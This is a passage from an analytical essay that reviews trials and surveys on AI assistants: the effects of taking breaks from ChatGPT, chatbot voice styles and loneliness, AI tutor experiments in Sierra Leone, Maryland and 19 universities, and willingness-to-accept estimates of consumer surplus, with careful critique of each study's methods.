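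Zhao and colleagues suggest that an assistant becomes a bigger part of people's routines over time. Someone who has asked ChatGPT everything for three years may have lost the habit of asking anyone else. But the researchers randomised only the break, not account age, so people who signed up early may differ from those who joined last year in other ways, such as being more likely to work alone.

The contrast between account age and daily time is also uncertain. Participants estimated their own daily use, and the trial excluded anyone who used ChatGPT for under 15 minutes. Judging by the reported p-values, the estimate for daily time has a margin of error of about 0.09, nearly as large as the average effect of the break. The trial could have missed a moderate relation with daily time, and the difference between the two estimates could be due to chance.

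Like the Facebook trials, this one left out people who wanted more money to stop, and those who took part knew what they were giving up. Unusually, dropout was higher in the control group. By the end of the fortnight, 74% of the control group were still answering surveys, against 86% of the people assigned to the long break, probably because the long-break group stood to earn $80 by completing the break. Reweighting for dropout gave similar results. Only 442 people answered the later follow-up (76% of the long-break group and 66% of the control group), so the figure of 0.16 is less reliable than the 0.10.

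### Varying the conversation

Researchers can also give everyone an assistant and vary what it is like. In a trial by MIT and OpenAI, Fang, Liu and colleagues asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks (*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, 2025). They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic.

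Participants chose how long to talk beyond the daily minimum, and their averages ranged from one to 28 minutes a day. Those who talked longer were lonelier at the end of the month, saw less of other people and were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot, even after adjustment for their answers at the start. But the time they spent talking wasn't randomly assigned, and a lonely month may have led some people to talk to the chatbot more.

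The differences between the assigned versions were small. Among people who talked for the same amount of time, those assigned either voice were slightly less lonely than those assigned text, by 0.03 or 0.04 points on a scale from 1 to 4. People assigned personal topics were slightly lonelier than those who could choose any topic, but less dependent on the assistant.

Even the comparison between voice and text is not fully random once it is adjusted for time spent, because the version affected how long people talked. They averaged 6.2 minutes a day with the expressive voice and 4.4 with text. Suppose Tom would talk for four minutes by text but seven to the expressive voice. Adjusting for time compares Tom on text with people who talk for only four minutes even to the expressive voice, perhaps because they have friends to see. The voice would then appear to reduce loneliness even if it had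 no effect. Comparing the groups as assigned, without adjusting for time, would avoid this, as would randomly assigning how long people talk.

The trial also had no group without a chatbot. Across all the versions, people became slightly less lonely over the month and socialised slightly less. Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

Other trials have found that people feel better straight after a conversation. In *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025), people who talked to a chatbot felt better than people who wrote in a journal, especially when the topic was negative. Such improvements may not last. In Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial, the friendlier versions lifted mood about 2.5 percentage points more than the formal ones, but did not improve emotional health.

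*Tailored to you* (Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial by the UK AI Security Institute. People who had talked to an AI for 20 minutes later said they had followed its advice on matters such as health, careers and relationships, but they had no lasting gain in well-being.

Following advice is a choice, so a company could easily count it as evidence that the advice was good. People seem to exercise some judgement. *Tailored to you* cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which few people adopted an AI's moral advice when the AI justified it badly. But even sensible advice may do little for someone's life as a whole. A person who walks to work because an assistant suggested it may be a little healthier but answer a well-being questionnaire the same way as before. Others may have followed advice to do what they already planned to do.

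### Tutors that raised and lowered results

Test scores provide a standard for judging AI tutors that does not change with pupils' tastes, since coming to enjoy a tutor's company does not in itself raise a pupil's maths score. Researchers ran several large trials of AI tutors in the 2025–26 school year, and two of them found effects in opposite directions.

Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial in Sierra Leone, where teachers in randomly chosen classrooms used Google's Gemini in half of their maths lessons for eight weeks. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomly assigned instructors to offer or not offer an assistant that the University of Maryland had built from GPT-4o and course materials.

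| | Sierra Leone | University of Maryland |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 1,763 pupils in 48 classrooms | 2,379 undergraduates with 30 instructors |
| How they used the tutor | In pairs, in lessons that a teacher led | Alone, whenever they wanted |
| Uptake | 69% had at least 12 hours | About 15% used it at all |
| Usual style | Guiding questions | Direct answers, by default |
| Outcome | Maths test that an outside firm wrote and ran | Final course grade |
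| Effect | +0.26 standard deviations | −0.37 standard deviations |

The gain in Sierra Leone would take a pupil from the 50th percentile to the 60th, though the margin of error runs from almost no effect to nearly double the gain. It reflects the combined effect of Gemini, the devices and the structured lessons in pairs. Pupils in the comparison group had none of these, though their teachers had the same training. Pupils who were already good at maths gained more. The researchers estimate that a pupil one standard deviation below average gained only about 0.06 standard deviations.

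The Maryland figure compares sections of the same course. Across all courses, the fall was 0.29 and not significant at the usual threshold. Students with access to the tutor also participated much less in online discussions, assignments and quizzes, by 0.90 standard deviations.

Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, doubts that the tutor lowered the grades, because so few students opened it. If about 15% of students in those sections used the tutor and it harmed only them, their grades would have to fall by about 2.5 standard deviations (0.37 ÷ 0.15) to lower the average by 0.37. That would put a typical student in the bottom 1% of the class. About 40% of those who used it had only one session.

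The tutor could have affected students who never opened it, for instance if instructors taught differently or students took its arrival as permission to use other AI tools. A simpler possibility is that a few strict markers ended up in the same group by chance, since instructors did their own grading and there were only 15 of them in each group. The university's provost told Palmer (2026), in *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*, that "we don't have clear findings from the study".

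The two trials' results are compatible because teachers in Sierra Leone made the tutor part of the lesson, while it was optional for the Maryland students, who mostly ignored it. *One Click Away* reports a school experiment with Khan Academy's AI tutor that falls between the two. Maths scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, much as they do when pupils use Khan Academy without AI. The median pupil messaged the tutor on only a third of the days they practised.

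Patterns of use would be a poor substitute for trials like these. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes another study led by Liu, which looked at a maths tutor called Goblins in Arizona middle schools. Pupils who solved more than 50 problems with it over the year scored 0.11 standard deviations higher than similar pupils who used it less or not at all, but they may have been keener on maths to begin with.

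### Learning more without engaging more

*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of the tutor trials, which measured learning, engagement and satisfaction together. Instructors designed AI tools for their own courses, such as coaches that ask questions and characters for students to interview. The trial covered 7,200 students in 55 classes. The researchers randomly chose which classes would start using the tools at once and which would wait a term, and compared each class with its own results from earlier years.

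Scores on supervised, in-person exams rose by 0.32 standard deviations when the researchers analysed individual students, and by 0.26 when they analysed class averages. Engagement, measured by records such as attendance and completed homework, did not change significantly (−0.07), and neither did satisfaction in course evaluations (−0.11). Given the margin of error, satisfaction is unlikely to have risen by more than about 0.1. A university that judged the tools only by attendance and course evaluations would have found no significant effect.

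A different satisfaction question would have given a much more favourable result. In a separate survey of the classes with AI, students who said the tools had improved their experience outnumbered those who said the tools had made it worse by 16 to 1. That answer happens to agree with the exam results, but students might have said the same about a tool that did their homework for them.

There are reasons for some caution about the exam result. After registering their plan, the researchers decided to leave out courses where students could have used AI in the exam. This was sensible, since those scores would partly measure the AI, but it was not part of the original plan. Most of the courses were in applied subjects such as statistics and data analysis. Students in the comparison classes could also use ordinary chatbots, so the trial measures what well-designed tools add when students already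 have access to chatbots such as ChatGPT.

The exams were useful because students sat them without help. Liu and colleagues cite earlier studies in which AI improved people's work while they had it but left them doing worse without it. AI doesn't always have this effect. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, let some undergraduates use ordinary AI tools while they studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay about it. On later tests without AI, these students scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than the others, and the difference was still there a week later. In *StudentBench* (2026), which had 2,383 participants, an hour with an AI tutor raised scores on questions from the GRE, a US graduate school entrance exam, as much as an hour with a human tutor did.

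### What people would accept to give AI up

Exams cover only students' uses of assistants. To value all uses, economists have gone back to willingness to accept. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked representative samples of American adults whether they would give up all AI tools for one month in exchange for a stated sum. The choice was hypothetical, and each person saw one sum, drawn at random from seven between $1 and $500.

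The researchers then fitted a curve for the probability that a user accepts an offer of p dollars:

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + e^−(α + β ln p))

The median valuation, e^(−α/β), is the offer that half of users would accept. The mean is the area under the curve that plots the share of users who would refuse each offer, up to $500. In March 2026 the median was $11.48 and the mean $124.50. Multiplying the mean by 115 million users and twelve months gives a consumer surplus of about $172 billion a year.

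The same method gave $116 billion for July 2025, and Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* puts the figure for July 2026 at $183 billion. Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes an earlier estimate by Collis and Brynjolfsson of $97 billion for 2024. The growth came mostly from higher valuations until March 2026. Since then it has come from new users, while individual valuations have fallen slightly.

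The mean is almost eleven times the median because a minority would refuse large sums. About 12% turned down even $500, and they contribute roughly $60 of the $124.50 mean (0.12 × $500). The meaning of nearly half of the national figure therefore depends on why these people refused. A programmer might refuse because she would lose more than $500 in income, and someone else because they can't face a month of evenings without an assistant to talk to. Zhao and colleagues' trial provides no evidence about either of them, because it admitted only people who would stop for $40 a week.

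Frequency of use was the strongest predictor of how much people valued their assistant. The median valuation was about $37 a month higher among regular users than among infrequent users. Brynjolfsson and colleagues interpret high valuations as large benefits. But Asha and Ben both came to want four times as much money to give up their assistant, although only Asha's life had improved.

Suppose that, because of habit, a month without AI is now worth $50 less to an average user than before they tried it. They still ask for $124.50 to give it up for a month, but only $74.50 of that is a gain over their old life. Across all users, each $10 a month of loss from habit reduces the surplus by about $14 billion a year. The typical user, who would stop for less than $12, shows little sign of dependence, so most of any correction would probably come from the minority with very high valuations.

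Brynjolfsson and colleagues say their estimate leaves out possible side effects such as "digital addiction" and the loss or gain of expertise. But a loss of expertise can raise the estimate when it should lower it. A programmer who can no longer debug a long program unaided would want more money to give up his assistant than when he still could, so the survey would count his lost skill as extra benefit from AI.

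Rising valuations are therefore hard to interpret. The median rose from $3.39 to $11.48 between July 2025 and March 2026. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point to better models as a reason, which is very plausible because the models improved a great deal. People may also have found new uses for them or become less able to manage without them, and a survey of prices can't separate these explanations. A trial could help by randomly assigning a long break, then measuring what people can do unaided and how much they would charge to go without AI again.

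### What assistants share with feeds

Assistants used for companionship or personal advice are about as hard to evaluate as feeds, for the same reasons. For example, a worker who gives up AI while her colleagues keep using it may fall behind them, much as a student who left TikTok while other students stayed would miss out. If she asks a colleague for help, the colleague may also put her question to ChatGPT.

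Assistants are easier to evaluate when they help with a task whose result someone else can check. Researchers can interpret an exam score or a working program the same way whether or not the user has grown attached to the assistant. They can also often get a result within a school term, and can test an assistant on people who have never used it. Feeds seldom produce a comparable result to check, because most people don't open them to get a particular thing done.

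Someone still has to choose the task, and Jonas's result would depend on whether he could use his assistant during the test. The choice is easier for students, because they usually take a course so that they can do something afterwards without the tutor.

An assistant that improves results on a task can also have drawbacks elsewhere. About a quarter of the instructors who used AI in Li and colleagues' trial noticed students turning to them less, and one said that fewer came to office hours. At Maryland, students who used the tutor were more likely than others in the same classes to report asking their instructors fewer questions. Zhao and colleagues' participants described something similar when they went back to asking people for help. For some students, fewer visits to an instructor's office may only save time, while others may lose contact with the one person on campus who knew their name.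 Exam scores can't be used to distinguish these students, but a trial could also ask them whom they had talked to that week.
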